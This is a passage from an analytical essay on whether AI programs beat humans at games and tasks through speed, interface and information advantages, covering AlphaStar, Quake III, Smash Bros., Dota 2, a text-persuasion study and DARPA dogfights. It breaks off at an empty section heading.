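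In a better-controlled comparison, DeepMind trained one new version with the camera and one with the full view. After seven days, both had ratings above 7,000 on DeepMind's internal scale, and the camera version was almost as strong. But these ratings came from games against other programs, and if those programs never tried raids like MaNa's, the ratings could not reflect the weakness.

Vinyals and colleagues later tested the two views on versions that had only learned to imitate human games. The version with the full view won 96% of games against the strongest standard opponent built into StarCraft II, and the version with the camera won 87%, a difference of about 220 points by the usual Elo formula. DeepMind's internal ratings suggest that further training may shrink the gap. Neither test measured how much the full view helped against a professional.

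### The limits on the ladder version

For the ladder games, DeepMind worked out new limits with professional players and staff from Blizzard, the game's publisher. AlphaStar could give at most 22 commands in any five seconds, not counting duplicates. That is less than half of the 50 allowed in December, if the two rules count commands in the same way. Moving the camera now counted as a command.

AlphaStar's reactions were delayed in two ways. It took about 110 ms to process an observation and act on it. It also scheduled each observation in advance, on average 370 ms after the last and sometimes several seconds after. An event at a random moment would go unobserved for at least 185 ms on average, so a typical response took roughly 300 ms or more. But if something happened just before a scheduled observation, AlphaStar could respond in 110 ms, faster than a person can. Researchers working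 on other games have varied such delays on purpose.

AlphaStar's camera was only partly like a person's. For enemy units off screen, Vinyals and colleagues gave it little more than their owner and position, which is roughly what a person can learn from a dot on the overview map. But AlphaStar could select its own units anywhere on the map, and it could target places more accurately than people off screen, though less accurately on screen. For units in view, it received facts that a person has to infer or remember, such as how soon a unit could fire again. It also didn't play from the picture on the screen, which was part of the StarCraft milestone in a 2016 survey of AI experts.

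The paper compares AlphaStar's action rate on the ladder with that of human players. The game's own count of "effective" actions is meant to leave out redundant ones. The peak is the rate a player exceeded only 0.1% of the time.

| Race | AlphaStar: average APM | AlphaStar: effective average | People: average APM | People: effective average | AlphaStar: effective peak | People: effective peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
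| Terran | 200 | 183 | 260 | 174 | 487 | 671 |
| Protoss | 205 | 187 | 234 | 165 | 503 | 739 |
| Zerg | 259 | 211 | 317 | 205 | 655 | 1,259 |

Human players' average APM also includes a lot of padding. About a third of their actions are excluded from the effective count, compared with about a tenth of AlphaStar's, or a fifth when it played Zerg. When only effective actions are counted, AlphaStar is slightly faster on average than human players with every race.

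Vinyals and colleagues put more weight on AlphaStar's peak action rates, which were well below the human peaks. This comparison has the same fault as the one between MaNa's peak and AlphaStar's in January. The highest human rate with Zerg was 4,199 APM, or 70 actions a second, which surely came from a held-down key. Counting only effective actions barely lowers it, to 4,166. So AlphaStar's lower peak doesn't show that it fought at a human pace.

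Korzekwa's quick look at ladder replays is better evidence, though informal. In games that players believed they had played against AlphaStar, he saw no peak above 380 APM, and the peaks he did see came outside combat. TLO, who advised DeepMind on the limits, judged AlphaStar's control excellent but not superhuman. He also co-wrote the paper, so his judgment isn't independent.

### Strength at different action limits

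Vinyals and colleagues also compared versions of AlphaStar under different action limits, which comes closest to the experiment that the critics wanted. Each version played only Protoss against Protoss on a single map, and was trained much less than the ladder version.

| Action limit | Commands per five seconds | Rating | Expected score against the 100% version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 1,145 | 27% |
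| 25% | 5.5 | 1,419 | 42% |
| 50% | 11 | 1,536 | 50% |
| 100% (as on the ladder) | 22 | 1,540 | – |
| 200% | 44 | 1,411 | 42% |
| No limit | – | 1,392 | 41% |

The last column is calculated from the ratings with the paper's formula, which uses e (about 2.72) where the usual Elo formula uses 10. A 100-point gap therefore indicates a smaller advantage here than in chess.

Halving the limit on commands barely reduced AlphaStar's performance. At a quarter of the limit, it would still be expected to score about 42% against the version with the full limit. This is good evidence that the ladder version did not depend on giving as many commands as its limit allowed. It is weaker evidence about the role of precision, because every remaining command was exact. Since one command can count as three ordinary actions, half the limit still allowed up to 396 APM on the game's counter.

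More surprisingly, raising the limit made AlphaStar weaker. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the faster versions may have refined their micro during training instead of learning varied strategies. The version with double the limit was allowed 44 commands in five seconds, close to the 50 allowed in December, so the result might seem to support DeepMind's original claim that speed had not decided the matches.

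This test doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because the opponents were other versions of AlphaStar with equally precise control. Massed Stalkers might fail against a program that can control its units just as well, yet easily beat a person who can't. The result also depends on the short training, since a faster version might catch up after learning more strategies.

### Anonymous games as a test

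The ladder games avoided several problems of the show matches. AlphaStar played all three races against many opponents instead of two, and the ladder's software chose the opponents and maps. It used anonymous accounts and met only players who had agreed to take part, as most had. Opponents therefore had little reason to treat it differently than other players or to try odd tactics to see how a machine would react.

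AlphaStar didn't stay anonymous, because replays showed that it never used control groups, the keyboard shortcuts with which practically every strong player selects units. Lowko, a Dutch player who broadcasts his games, beat an opponent that dropped workers into his base to fight, and recognised the oddities when he watched the replay. Players identified the midpoint version, which had trained for 27 days, after 50 games, so DeepMind stopped testing it while its rating was still rising. DeepMind spread the final version's games over several accounts.

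The final version of AlphaStar played 30 games with each race. The paper also applies its rating method to TLO's latest 200 games, which gives him 6,334 points and allows a direct comparison with AlphaStar.

| AlphaStar's race | Wins | Rating | Ranked players above it (of about 90,000) | Implied chance of beating TLO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 25 of 30 | 6,275 | about 60 | 46% |
| Terran | 18 of 30 | 6,048 | about 130 | 31% |
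| Zerg | 18 of 30 | 5,835 | about 220 | 19% |

All three ratings were at the level of Grandmaster, the top league, which is limited to 200 players in each region. With only thirty games, each rating has a standard error of 130 to 155 points by a rough calculation. AlphaStar may therefore have been as good as TLO or somewhat better with Protoss, but it was almost certainly worse with Zerg.

Judging by these ratings, the final version appears to have been weaker than the one that beat MaNa 5–0 in December, even though it had trained about three times as long. A player with a 46% chance in each game wins five in a row only about 2% of the time, and MaNa ranked higher than TLO. The new camera and action limits are an obvious explanation, but the final version also had to handle all three races and several maps, which is harder, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the limits.

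The ladder probably made AlphaStar look harder to exploit than it was. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their test did not directly measure how well the program would hold up against someone who played it repeatedly to find weaknesses. In replays that players shared, Korzekwa saw the suspected AlphaStar accounts block themselves into their own base with buildings, crowd their army into dangerous bottlenecks, and stick to a failing plan. MaNa said in DeepMind's October post that he could still spot weaknesses.

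The Nature paper reports no arranged match against a leading professional under the new limits. mxdwn (2019) reported that visitors to BlizzCon, Blizzard's convention, could challenge AlphaStar that year, but open games at a convention are a much looser test than an arranged match. Below its headline, Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* made the narrower claim that AlphaStar had beaten "all but the very best humans", which is about as much as the ladder results support. With a camera and less than half its earlier action limit, AlphaStar still played at Grandmaster level with every race, but the results did not establish that it could beat the best players under those conditions.

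## Experiments that slow the machine to human speed

In several games, researchers have made a program react later or aim worse, then counted how often it still won. Nobody replayed the Jeopardy! match with Watson buzzing more slowly, or AlphaStar's ten wins with a slower AlphaStar.

### Two ways to apply a limit

Researchers usually slow the machine with an action delay. *At Human Speed* (Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum, 2018) describes a simple way to build one. The program's choices go into a queue of fixed length d. At each step, the newest choice joins the back and the game carries out the one at the front, so every action takes effect d steps after the program chose it.

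Many video games run at 60 frames a second, which makes a frame about 17 ms long. Programs often act only once every few frames. If a program acts every f frames, its average reaction time is

reaction time = d × f + (f − 1) / 2 frames

The program's total delay is the time added by its queue plus the average wait before it next looks at the game. With a queue of seven steps and an action every two frames, the total is 14.5 frames, or about 242 ms. An average person takes about 250 ms to respond to something they see, and Firoiu and colleagues regard 12 frames (200 ms) as the fastest plausible human reaction.

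Aim is easier to spoil. The experimenter simply throws away some of the program's hits at random.

Researchers can impose either limit on a finished program or train a new one under it from the start. Limiting a finished program changes only its speed, so it tests how much that speed contributed. If the program still wins, it didn't need the speed, but if it loses, the cause may be that it learned tactics that only work at full speed.

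Retraining lets the program adapt to the delay, so it is the better test of how well a machine can play at human speed. But the retrained program is a different one, and its results can't show why the original won. A poor result is also ambiguous, since a delay can make a game harder to learn as well as harder to play.

### Aim and response time in Quake III

DeepMind tried both in the Capture the Flag mode of Quake III Arena. Two teams try to steal each other's flag and carry it home, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. Players can tag opponents with a gadget to send them back to their base.

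In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained agents (programs that learn by playing) on about 450,000 games, with computer-generated maps that kept changing. They then held a tournament with 40 people experienced in first-person games. Teams of two people captured on average 16 fewer flags per game than teams of two agents.

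The agents saw a picture only 84 pixels square, 15 times a second, and received no structured input. Their controls were also coarser than a person's. People saw a sharper picture and could tag opponents from farther away than the agents could, but at short range the agents were faster and more accurate.

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent appears to attempted tag | 258 ms | 559 ms |
| Opponent appears to successful tag | 233 ms | 627 ms |
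| Tagging accuracy | 80% | 48% |
| Share of tags made at long range | 0.5% | 17% |

These response times run from when an opponent comes into view to when the player fires with that opponent near the centre of the screen, so they include turning, aiming and deciding as well as reacting. The agents' 258 ms is about what a person needs in a simple reaction test, but people playing the game took twice as long. Strong human players were not significantly faster than average ones, which suggests that something other than speed made them better.

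Jaderberg and colleagues tested the effect of accuracy by discarding some of the trained agents' tags in games against scripted bots at the third of five difficulty levels. The agents won nearly every game at their normal 80% accuracy, and still won 90% of games at 40%, which is below human accuracy.

When limited to human accuracy, the agents beat these bots more often than people did, but their average margin in flags was about the same as people's. Limiting their accuracy therefore removed most or all of their lead over people in this test, as measured by flags.

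The test of response time was cruder, because the researchers discarded some of the agents' attempts to tag instead of inserting a pause. An agent had to keep trying, which raised its average time to a successful tag. The win rate did not change until that time passed 375 ms, and at 448 ms the win rate had fallen to 85%. Discarding more than 90% of attempts did not slow the agents any further, so the test never reached human speed, which was 627 ms by the same measure.

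Win rates near 100% can also hide large changes in strength. By the Elo formula, a team that wins 99% of its games is rated about 800 points above its opponent, one that wins 90% about 380, and one that wins 85% about 300. If the agents started at 99%, worse aim lowered their rating by roughly 420 points and slower tagging by roughly 500. They still won most games against mediocre bots, but the same drop could decide a match against strong human players.

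The retraining experiment is more convincing. A year later, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019), in *Capture the Flag*, trained new agents that saw everything 267 ms late (four of the agents' time steps). Strong human players won only 21% of their games against these agents, and intermediate players won 12%. The agents tagged opponents about as often as people did but captured, picked up and recovered more flags.

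This is good evidence that the agents could beat experienced players without superhuman reactions. They played from pictures, and against people instead of bots. The result doesn't show that they could beat the best players, because the "strong" players in the 2018 tournament were the top eight of the 40 participants.

Even after twelve hours of practice, two professional games testers won only 25% of games against the original agents on changing maps and drew 6.3%. Testers won 30% against the delayed agents. The comparison is rough, but if DeepMind ran the two tests in the same way, the lag raised the testers' win rate by only about five percentage points.

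The testers did much better when the map stayed the same. After six hours of practice on one complex map, they could beat the original agents consistently. They studied the routes the agents usually took, drew their own maps, and talked to each other throughout to avoid them. The agents kept their full speed and accuracy in these games, but the testers could predict where they would go.

### Losing the reactions in Super Smash Bros.

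Reactions matter more in Super Smash Bros. Melee, a 2001 fighting game in which players try to knock each other off a stage. In *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. Melee*, Firoiu, Whitney and Tenenbaum (2017) trained a program for two weeks against older copies of itself and took it to two tournaments. They list its results against ten players ranked between 16th and 70th. It scored more knockouts than it conceded against each of them, 65 to 36 in total.

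The program read positions and movements from the game's memory and reacted in two frames (33 ms), while people need over 200 ms. Firoiu and colleagues replied that the program played Captain Falcon, perhaps the popular character least able to exploit fast reactions, because his attacks take around 15 frames (250 ms) to become active.

That argument covers only the program's own attacks. The program's opponents normally played Captain Falcon too, so their attacks were just as slow to start. A program with a reaction time of 33 ms has about 200 ms left to get out of the way, while a person who needs over 200 ms to react has almost no time left and must guess. The choice of character may therefore have helped the program's defence more than it hurt its attack.

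When Firoiu and colleagues trained the program with a delay, it stayed fairly strong at two or four frames, but its performance dropped sharply at around six to ten. If these are the game's own frames, the longer delays are 100 to 170 ms, still shorter than a person's reaction time. The researchers suspected that slow reactions were only part of the problem. A delay also puts more time between an action and its reward, which makes it harder for the program to learn which action earned the reward.

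In the 2018 study, Firoiu and colleagues also trained programs on six Atari games with delays of up to 333 ms. Scores fell as the delay grew in every game except Ms. Pac-Man, where the results were mixed. Programs playing against Melee's built-in opponent also learned more slowly and finished with lower scores as the delay increased in steps of only 50 ms.

With a delay, the game may change unpredictably before a program's action takes effect. A Melee character can be in any of more than 300 animation states, such as running, crouching or reeling from a hit, and a good move in one state may be useless in another. A hit can also become a miss if the opponent moves slightly.

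In principle the program can work this out, because it also receives the list of its actions still in the queue. But with A possible actions and a queue of length d, there are A^d possible lists. The 2017 program had 54 actions, so a seven-step queue would have about 1.3 trillion possible lists.

People face the same problem whenever they catch a ball. Experiments on perception suggest that the brain constantly predicts the near future, which is why a moving object can appear ahead of its real position. Firoiu and colleagues gave their program something similar, a model P that takes a state of the game and an action and predicts the next state. If s(t) is the latest state the program has seen and a(t−d) to a(t−1) are its waiting actions, the program calculates

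p(0) = s(t)

p(i + 1) = P(p(i), a(t−d+i)), for i = 0 to d − 1

After d rounds, p(d) is a guess at the state of the game when the program's next action will take effect. The program then chooses an action to suit that predicted state instead of the old state.

The final test was a series of games against Professor Pro, the top British player, who ranked 41st internationally. The reaction times below come from the formula given earlier.

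| Queue | Reaction time | Prediction | Days of training | Wins–losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 steps | 208 ms | None | 7 | 0–6 |
| 6 steps | 208 ms | All 6 steps | 3 | 3–5 |
| 7 steps | 242 ms | All 7 steps | 10 | 2–5 |

Prediction seems to have helped a lot, since the version with it won three games after less than half as much training, but the sample is tiny. If the two versions with a six-step queue had been equally strong, the predicting one would still have taken all three wins about 15% of the time. Better evidence comes from training programs against each other with a shorter queue, where the version that predicted every step won by a wide margin.

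Prediction did not fully make up for the slower reactions. The fast program of 2017 had outscored a player who was also ranked 41st, by 8 knockouts to 5, while the slowed versions with prediction won 5 games and lost 10. The comparison is loose because the programs were trained differently and one score counts knockouts while the other counts games. Still, it is the clearest sign in any of these games that superhuman reactions made the difference between beating professionals and losing to them.

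A machine may not need superhuman reactions to play Melee at the top level. Professor Pro's reactions were presumably no faster than other people's, and he won because he anticipated better or chose better moves. The slowed programs had only days to learn to anticipate, and their model did not account for the opponent's intentions. The model also took so much computation that, with nine steps of prediction, the program could no longer keep up with the game.

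### Reactions in place of strategy

A program that can react to every move may never learn to anticipate its opponent. *FootsiesGym* (McDonald, Tsang and Kerr, 2026) tested this possibility on Footsies, a fighting game with only four attacks. A player hit by either of the two special attacks loses the round.

Each attack has a startup time, the number of frames before it can hit. A defender who waits to see an attack can block it only by reacting within that time. The programs act every four frames, so they may take up to four more frames to detect an attack. The last three columns of this table follow from these figures.

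| Attack | Startup | Can block on sight with no delay | With 8 frames of delay | With 12 frames of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal attack | 4 frames | Always | Never | Never |
| Directional attack | 3 frames | Sometimes | Never | Never |
| Special attack | 11 frames | Always | Sometimes | Never |
| Directional special attack | 2 frames | Sometimes | Never | Never |

With a delay of 12 frames (200 ms), players can't see an attack in time to block it. They have to predict what the opponent will do, much as in rock-paper-scissors. They can still react when an attack misses, because the attacker stays exposed for at least 15 frames afterwards.

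McDonald and colleagues trained programs with no delay and with 12 frames of delay, keeping everything else the same, and repeated each experiment five times. The undelayed programs did better than the delayed ones against an opponent that pressed buttons at random. But they did very badly against an opponent that did nothing, while the delayed programs won nearly every round. The researchers also watched the games and judged the undelayed programs to be brittle in general.

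The likely explanation is that the undelayed programs had learned to wait for an attack and punish it. This works well against an opponent who keeps attacking, but if the opponent stands still, the program has nothing to react to and the round runs out of time.

The evidence is limited because neither test opponent could play and no people took part. An agent can also fail to attack a motionless opponent without losing to it. McDonald and colleagues acknowledge that a cautious, reactive style may even be harder to exploit. They also found that play became almost random when the delay was very long.

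Even so, the result fits the surprising finding that AlphaStar became weaker when DeepMind loosened its action limits. In both cases, a program that could act faster during training seems to have learned less strategy. A developer who wants a program with good judgement would probably do better to impose the delay from the start of training than to add it just before a match.

### What a delay leaves in place

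Slowing a program to human reaction times does not remove its other advantages. A program that acts on every second frame of a game running at 60 frames per second takes 1,800 actions a minute, even if each action is delayed. It may also have better data than a person, and it doesn't get tired.

Tiredness probably affected a contest in Blade & Soul, an online game in which two players duel for up to three minutes. *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Rho and colleagues, 2019) describes three agents trained at NCSOFT, a South Korean company, with different rewards to give them different styles. The aggressive agent lost points as time passed and for keeping its distance. The defensive agent had neither penalty and put more weight on its own health than on damage to its opponent. The third agent was in between.

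For the matches against professionals, Oh and colleagues delayed the agents by an average of 230 ms, which they report as the professionals' average reaction time in the game. Two former world champions played the agents in private, and three other professionals played them at the 2018 world championship.

| Opponent | Aggressive | Balanced | Defensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional 1, private games | 5–1 | 2–1 | 1–2 |
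| Professional 2, private games | 4–0 | 2–4 | 4–1 |
| Three professionals, live event | 2–0 | 1–2 | 0–2 |
| Total | 11–1 | 5–7 | 5–5 |

The agents won 21 of 34 games overall, but only three of the seven live games. Agents with the same delay can get very different results against people. If all three had been equally strong, the aggressive agent would have done this well only about 1% of the time. Oh and colleagues report no games without the delay, so their study can't show how much faster reactions would have added.

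According to the two former champions, part of the reason may be that people often need a break between bursts of fighting, which the aggressive agent never gave them. Games between programs fit this explanation, because constant attack gave no special advantage against an opponent that didn't need to rest. Each agent played 1,000 games against the same baseline program, and the aggressive one won 59.5%, slightly less than the balanced agent (63.8%) and the defensive one (63.2%).

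The 11–1 score probably reflects stamina as well as skill, even though the reaction times were fair. It may also reflect other factors, such as professionals being less used to such relentless opponents. The two former champions could play as many games as they liked against each agent, which makes the totals less reliable than those from a fixed schedule.

An agent that acts at a modest rate can still have an advantage in what it sees. The program in *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) acted less often than AlphaStar and beat two Grandmaster StarCraft II players 7–0 and 4–1, but it did not have to use the game's camera.

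### Slowing a writer

Speed can matter even in tasks that don't require quick reflexes. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had language models and people compete at persuasion. Each persuader held a text conversation with a member of the public about a British policy question, and the researchers measured how far that person's agreement moved on a scale from 0 to 100.

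The strongest human group were elite competitive debaters, who could win up to £1,000. After the AI beat them, 43 returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against it and see what it would have written in their place. The AI still moved opinions 4.1 points more than they did.

An AI reply averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters had needed about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore added a version of the AI limited to human length and speed.

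| | Words per message | Delay before reply | Persuasive effect compared with unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 points lower |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 points lower |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 second | – |

The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 points in the debaters' favour to 1.6 in the AI's. Conversations with the restricted AI lasted about as many turns as those with the unrestricted one, so shorter conversations don't explain the drop.

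Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's lead to the amount of information it can supply. The restriction cut checkable factual claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation. Across the human and AI groups, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion, while the average number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference in persuasiveness between AI and people.

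Because the restriction changed length and speed together, we can't tell from the experiment which mattered more. Length seems the more likely cause, since readers can't be persuaded by claims that were left out, but a fast reply may also help hold a reader's attention. The researchers imposed the word limit through the AI's instructions and did not retrain it, so a model trained to persuade in 50 words might do better.

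Hackenburg and colleagues changed the length of answers directly, which gives stronger evidence than the statistical correction researchers had to rely on in Chatbot Arena. Their result suggests that the unrestricted AI won by saying more in the time, not by choosing better arguments, though the restricted AI's tie with some of the world's best debaters is still impressive. For predicting AI's effect on an election, the unrestricted result is more useful, because a campaign would have no reason to slow its AI down.

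### Results before and after the limit

Only some of these experiments used the same opponents with and without the limit. The Super Smash Bros. rows differ in both opponents and scoring, so they give only a rough idea of how much the delay weakened the machine's play.

| Game or task | Limit | Applied to | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quake III | Accuracy cut from 80% to 40% | Finished agents | Won about 100% against scripted bots | Won 90% |
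| Quake III | Successful tag slowed from 233 to 448 ms | Finished agents | Won about 100% against scripted bots | Won 85% |
| Quake III | 267 ms lag | Retrained agents | Professional testers won 25% | Professional testers won 30% |
| Super Smash Bros. | Reaction slowed from 33 to 208 ms, no prediction | New program | Outscored ten ranked players, 65–36 in knockouts | Lost 0–6 in games to one ranked player |
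| Super Smash Bros. | Reaction slowed from 33 ms to 208 or 242 ms, with prediction | New program | As above | Lost 5–10 in games to the same player |
| Footsies | 12 frames (200 ms) of delay | Retrained programs | Failed against a motionless opponent | Won nearly every round against it |
| Blade & Soul | Average delay of 230 ms | Agents in matches with professionals | No result without the delay | 11–1, 5–7 and 5–5 |
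| Persuasion by text | About 55 words and 92 seconds per reply | Finished AI, through instructions and a delay | 4.1 points ahead of coached debaters | Level with them |

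## Input handling: structured data, perfect information and the harness

A delay limits how soon a program can act, but not how much information it has when it does. In Dota 2, the team video game that OpenAI Five played, a person who wants to cast a spell has to find the target in a crowd, judge by eye whether it is in range, and perhaps click on it to check its condition. OpenAI Five received all of this as numbers before it chose an action. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) lists about 16,000 values that the program was given 7.5 times a second.

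| What a player needs to know | How a person finds out | What OpenAI Five received |
|---|---|---|
| Where the visible units are | Scans the screen and moves the camera | Coordinates of up to 189 units |
| Whether a target is close enough | Judges the distance by eye | The exact distance |
| How healthy a unit is | Reads a small bar or clicks on the unit | Its health now and over the last 16 readings |
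| Where a hidden enemy was last | Remembers | The enemy's last known data and the time since |
| Whether an enemy is casting a spell | Notices the animation | A yes-or-no value |
| When a projectile will hit | Estimates | The estimated time of arrival |

Structured input therefore spares a system much of the looking, mouse movement and remembering that a human player has to do. It also reduces the need to choose where to look, because OpenAI Five received data on every visible unit at once, much as AlphaStar did with its full view of the map.

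A program that receives structured data must still work out which of the 16,000 values matter, what the opponent is planning and what to do next. The data also omits anything the developers haven't encoded. Until mid-2018, for example, OpenAI Five had no data about shrapnel zones, areas under falling projectiles that people can see on the screen. According to OpenAI (2018), the program learned to walk out of these zones because its health was dropping, but it did not learn to avoid walking in.

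Structured input is also different from perfect information, which in game theory means that every player knows the whole current state of the game. Chess players have perfect information whether they look at a wooden board or a list of coordinates. OpenAI Five lacked it because Dota 2 hides enemies that are out of sight of a team's units and buildings, so the program had to guess where they were, as people do.

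One remedy is to make a program play from the picture on the screen, as DeepMind's Quake III agents did, or even through a camera pointed at a monitor, as in a proposed League of Legends match. Canaan and colleagues doubt that pixels alone would make a game fair, since a program could still measure whether a target is in range far more accurately than a person. They also worried that if only pixel-based results counted, research on strategy would have to wait for computer vision. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's language model GPT-5.6 Sol has finished Pokémon FireRed using only vision, which makes this worry somewhat less serious. But Pokémon, unlike Dota 2, lets players think for as long as they like.

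### From choice to action in Dota 2

In Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy the main building in each other's base, and a game lasts about 45 minutes. Each player controls one hero, a character with its own abilities. OpenAI Five used five copies of one neural network, one per hero. To act, a copy went through these steps:

1. It picked one of about eight available commands, such as moving, attacking or casting a particular spell. Simple filters had already removed commands that could not work, for example because no valid target was nearby.
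2. If the command needed a target, it picked one of the visible units from a list.
3. If the command needed a place, it picked one of 81 points on a grid around a unit.
4. It could also delay the command by up to three frames, but it never learned to make use of this.

OpenAI Five could choose the wrong target, but unlike a person with a mouse, it could not misclick.

The program's reactions slowed as the project went on. In June 2018 its reaction time was about 80 ms, as Greg Brockman of OpenAI explained in The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018). The game runs at 30 frames a second and the program looked at every fourth frame, so on average it saw an event 1.5 frames late and could respond one frame later, a total delay of 2.5 frames, or 82.5 ms. In the version that beat the world champions, OpenAI let the game run for four more frames while the network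 was calculating, largely to use its computers more efficiently. This raised the reaction time to 167–267 ms, with an average of 217 ms.

Comparing this with the human average of about 250 ms probably makes it look fairer than it is. Berner and colleagues concede that people probably react more slowly than average in a real game of Dota, and the people who played Quake III against DeepMind's agents took more than twice the average time to respond to an opponent.

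The AI researcher Mike Cook, whose 2018 blog post Canaan and colleagues discuss, accepted that a reaction time of 200 ms was comparable to a person's, but he thought some of OpenAI Five's plays still looked impossible for people, such as how it interrupted spells and combined its heroes' most powerful abilities. The structured input probably explains this. To interrupt a spell, a person has to notice an animation, recognise the spell, decide to respond, find the right key and aim. OpenAI Five received a value that changed when an enemy started using an ability, and it could respond with a single command, so it had much less to do in about the same time.

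Teamwork was also easier for OpenAI Five. Five people have to tell each other what they see and intend, whereas the program's five copies had identical networks and almost identical data, so they were likely to assess a situation the same way. In the final version, each copy also shared part of its processed input with the other four.

### The dispute over OpenAI Five's interface

Canaan and colleagues report that the technology site Motherboard called these advantages "basically cheating" and compared OpenAI Five to a team with "programmable mice and telepathy". Motherboard wanted the program to learn from the on-screen picture instead.

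OpenAI replied that it was studying strategy, not vision, and that rendering the training games as images would have taken thousands more processors. The program also had no facts that a person could not look up. OpenAI admitted that the differences mattered most in one-on-one games, but called the contest "relatively equitable" because people had learned from and adapted to its earlier one-on-one program. Dozens of professionals had practised against that program.

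Cost and research goals are good reasons to build a program this way, but they do not make its matches with people equal. The fact that people adapted does not make them equal either, since players can adapt to a handicap without removing it. Berner and colleagues write that they do not believe the differences bias the comparison much, but they report no experiment in which the program was limited to one screen at a time or had to click on units to get their data.

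OpenAI's record of changes to the program also raises a question about the claim of equal access to facts. On 18 August 2018, four days before OpenAI Five first played professionals at a major tournament, the team removed some "cheating" observations. The paper puts the word in quotation marks and does not explain what the observations were. They may have been trivial, but earlier versions seem to have received at least some data that OpenAI itself thought questionable.

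### Easier rules and stronger opponents

OpenAI's one-on-one program beat the professional Dendi in 2017. The team version then played these matches, which Berner and colleagues list with their conditions:

| Date | Opponents | OpenAI Five's wins–losses | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | OpenAI staff and audience teams | 4–0 | Same heroes for both teams, several couriers, no invisibility |
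| 5 August 2018 | Team of commentators | 2–1 | Several couriers; the audience chose heroes in the lost game |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1–2 | Several couriers |
| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming and Chinese Legends | 0–2 | Heroes set in advance |
| October 2018 – February 2019 | Team Lithium, SG Esports and Alliance | 10–0 | Varied |
| 13 April 2019 | OG, the world champions | 2–0 | 17 heroes |

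Couriers are units that carry items from the shop to the heroes. In normal play at the time, each team shared one courier, which the enemy could kill. In the early matches, each player had a courier that could not die, which made it easier to stay in a fight. After complaints from players, OpenAI dropped this and most other special rules before the matches of 22–23 August.

OpenAI Five lost both of those games, but the courier rule can't fully explain the losses, because Team Secret had already beaten the program with the easier rule in place. The opponents were also much stronger than those in June. By April 2019 the remaining restrictions were a pool of 17 heroes out of 117 and a ban on items that let one player control several units at once. OpenAI had dropped an eighteenth hero, Lich, because a game update had changed his abilities.

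Limiting the number of heroes simplified the game and probably also helped OpenAI Five choose its team. Before a game, the two sides take turns picking heroes. Seventeen heroes allow 4,900,896 possible pairings of two teams, few enough for OpenAI to calculate the program's chance of winning with each one in advance. The full set of heroes would allow about 22 quadrillion. OG had to choose from a pool that professionals never normally use. In the first game, OpenAI Five's estimate of its own chances rose from 52.8% to 65.1% after OG's first pick. That rise is equivalent to almost 90 Elo points, before play began. The estimate came from games the program had played against itself, so it may be wrong about heroes that people play differently.

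OpenAI has some evidence that lifting the 17-hero restriction would mainly have required more training. Training with 80 heroes was only about 20% slower than with 17. But the test covered just the early part of training, and nobody has shown that the version with 80 heroes would have reached the same level of play.

OpenAI Five already had structured data, exact targeting and a reaction time of about 200 ms when it lost to professionals in August 2018, so these advantages were not enough to win. Months of further training must have improved its decisions before it beat OG. After that match, OpenAI trained a new version from scratch with the final inputs and commands, and it won over 98% of its games against the version that had beaten OG, a gap of more than 670 Elo points. Both versions used the same interface, so the gap must come from better play. The new version could probably still beat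 professionals without a good deal of its interface advantage, but this evidence is indirect, because ratings from games between programs don't always carry over to games against people. The version that beat OG was weaker, and how it would have done without the advantage is unknown.

For four days in April 2019, OpenAI let the public play against the program. It won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. OpenAI counted 3,140 games that people abandoned as wins, including some abandoned before play began. Without them, the win rate is still 99.0%.

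Only 29 of 3,193 teams beat OpenAI Five, but Canaan and colleagues note that one team won ten games in a row. That streak can't be luck if OpenAI Five had the same 0.6% chance of losing every game. The team may have been far better than most, but it seems more likely that it found an approach the program could not handle and repeated it. OpenAI Five's fast access to data did not prevent these losses, presumably because the problem lay in how it used the data.

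### Exact knowledge in a dogfight

In air combat, finding the opponent and keeping it in sight is a large part of a pilot's job. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ended its AlphaDogfight Trials in August 2020 with five simulated duels. A program from Heron Systems, a small American company, won all five against an experienced F-16 pilot in a virtual-reality headset.

The program always knew the exact position and movement of both aircraft, so it could never lose sight of its opponent. This is close to perfect information, which OpenAI Five lacked. A pilot has to look over his shoulder and estimate range and angle, and a headset makes this harder.

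The rules allowed only guns, but the program was free to fly straight at its opponent and fire as the two closed. US Air Force training rules forbid such head-on gun attacks because the aircraft could collide. The pilot had therefore spent his career avoiding a manoeuvre that the program used freely, and neither side risked death in a simulated crash. The Trials included no duels with uncertain data or without head-on attacks, so the score can't show whether the program also chose better manoeuvres.

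From December 2022, DARPA and the US Air Force let AI programs fly the X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots on board. In September 2023, the X-62A flew close-range dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA reported that the safety pilots never had to take over during them, but it did not announce who won. The flights established that a program can manoeuvre a real jet near another aircraft within safety rules, but not that it can beat a human pilot on equal terms.

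### ARC-AGI-3 and the model's memory

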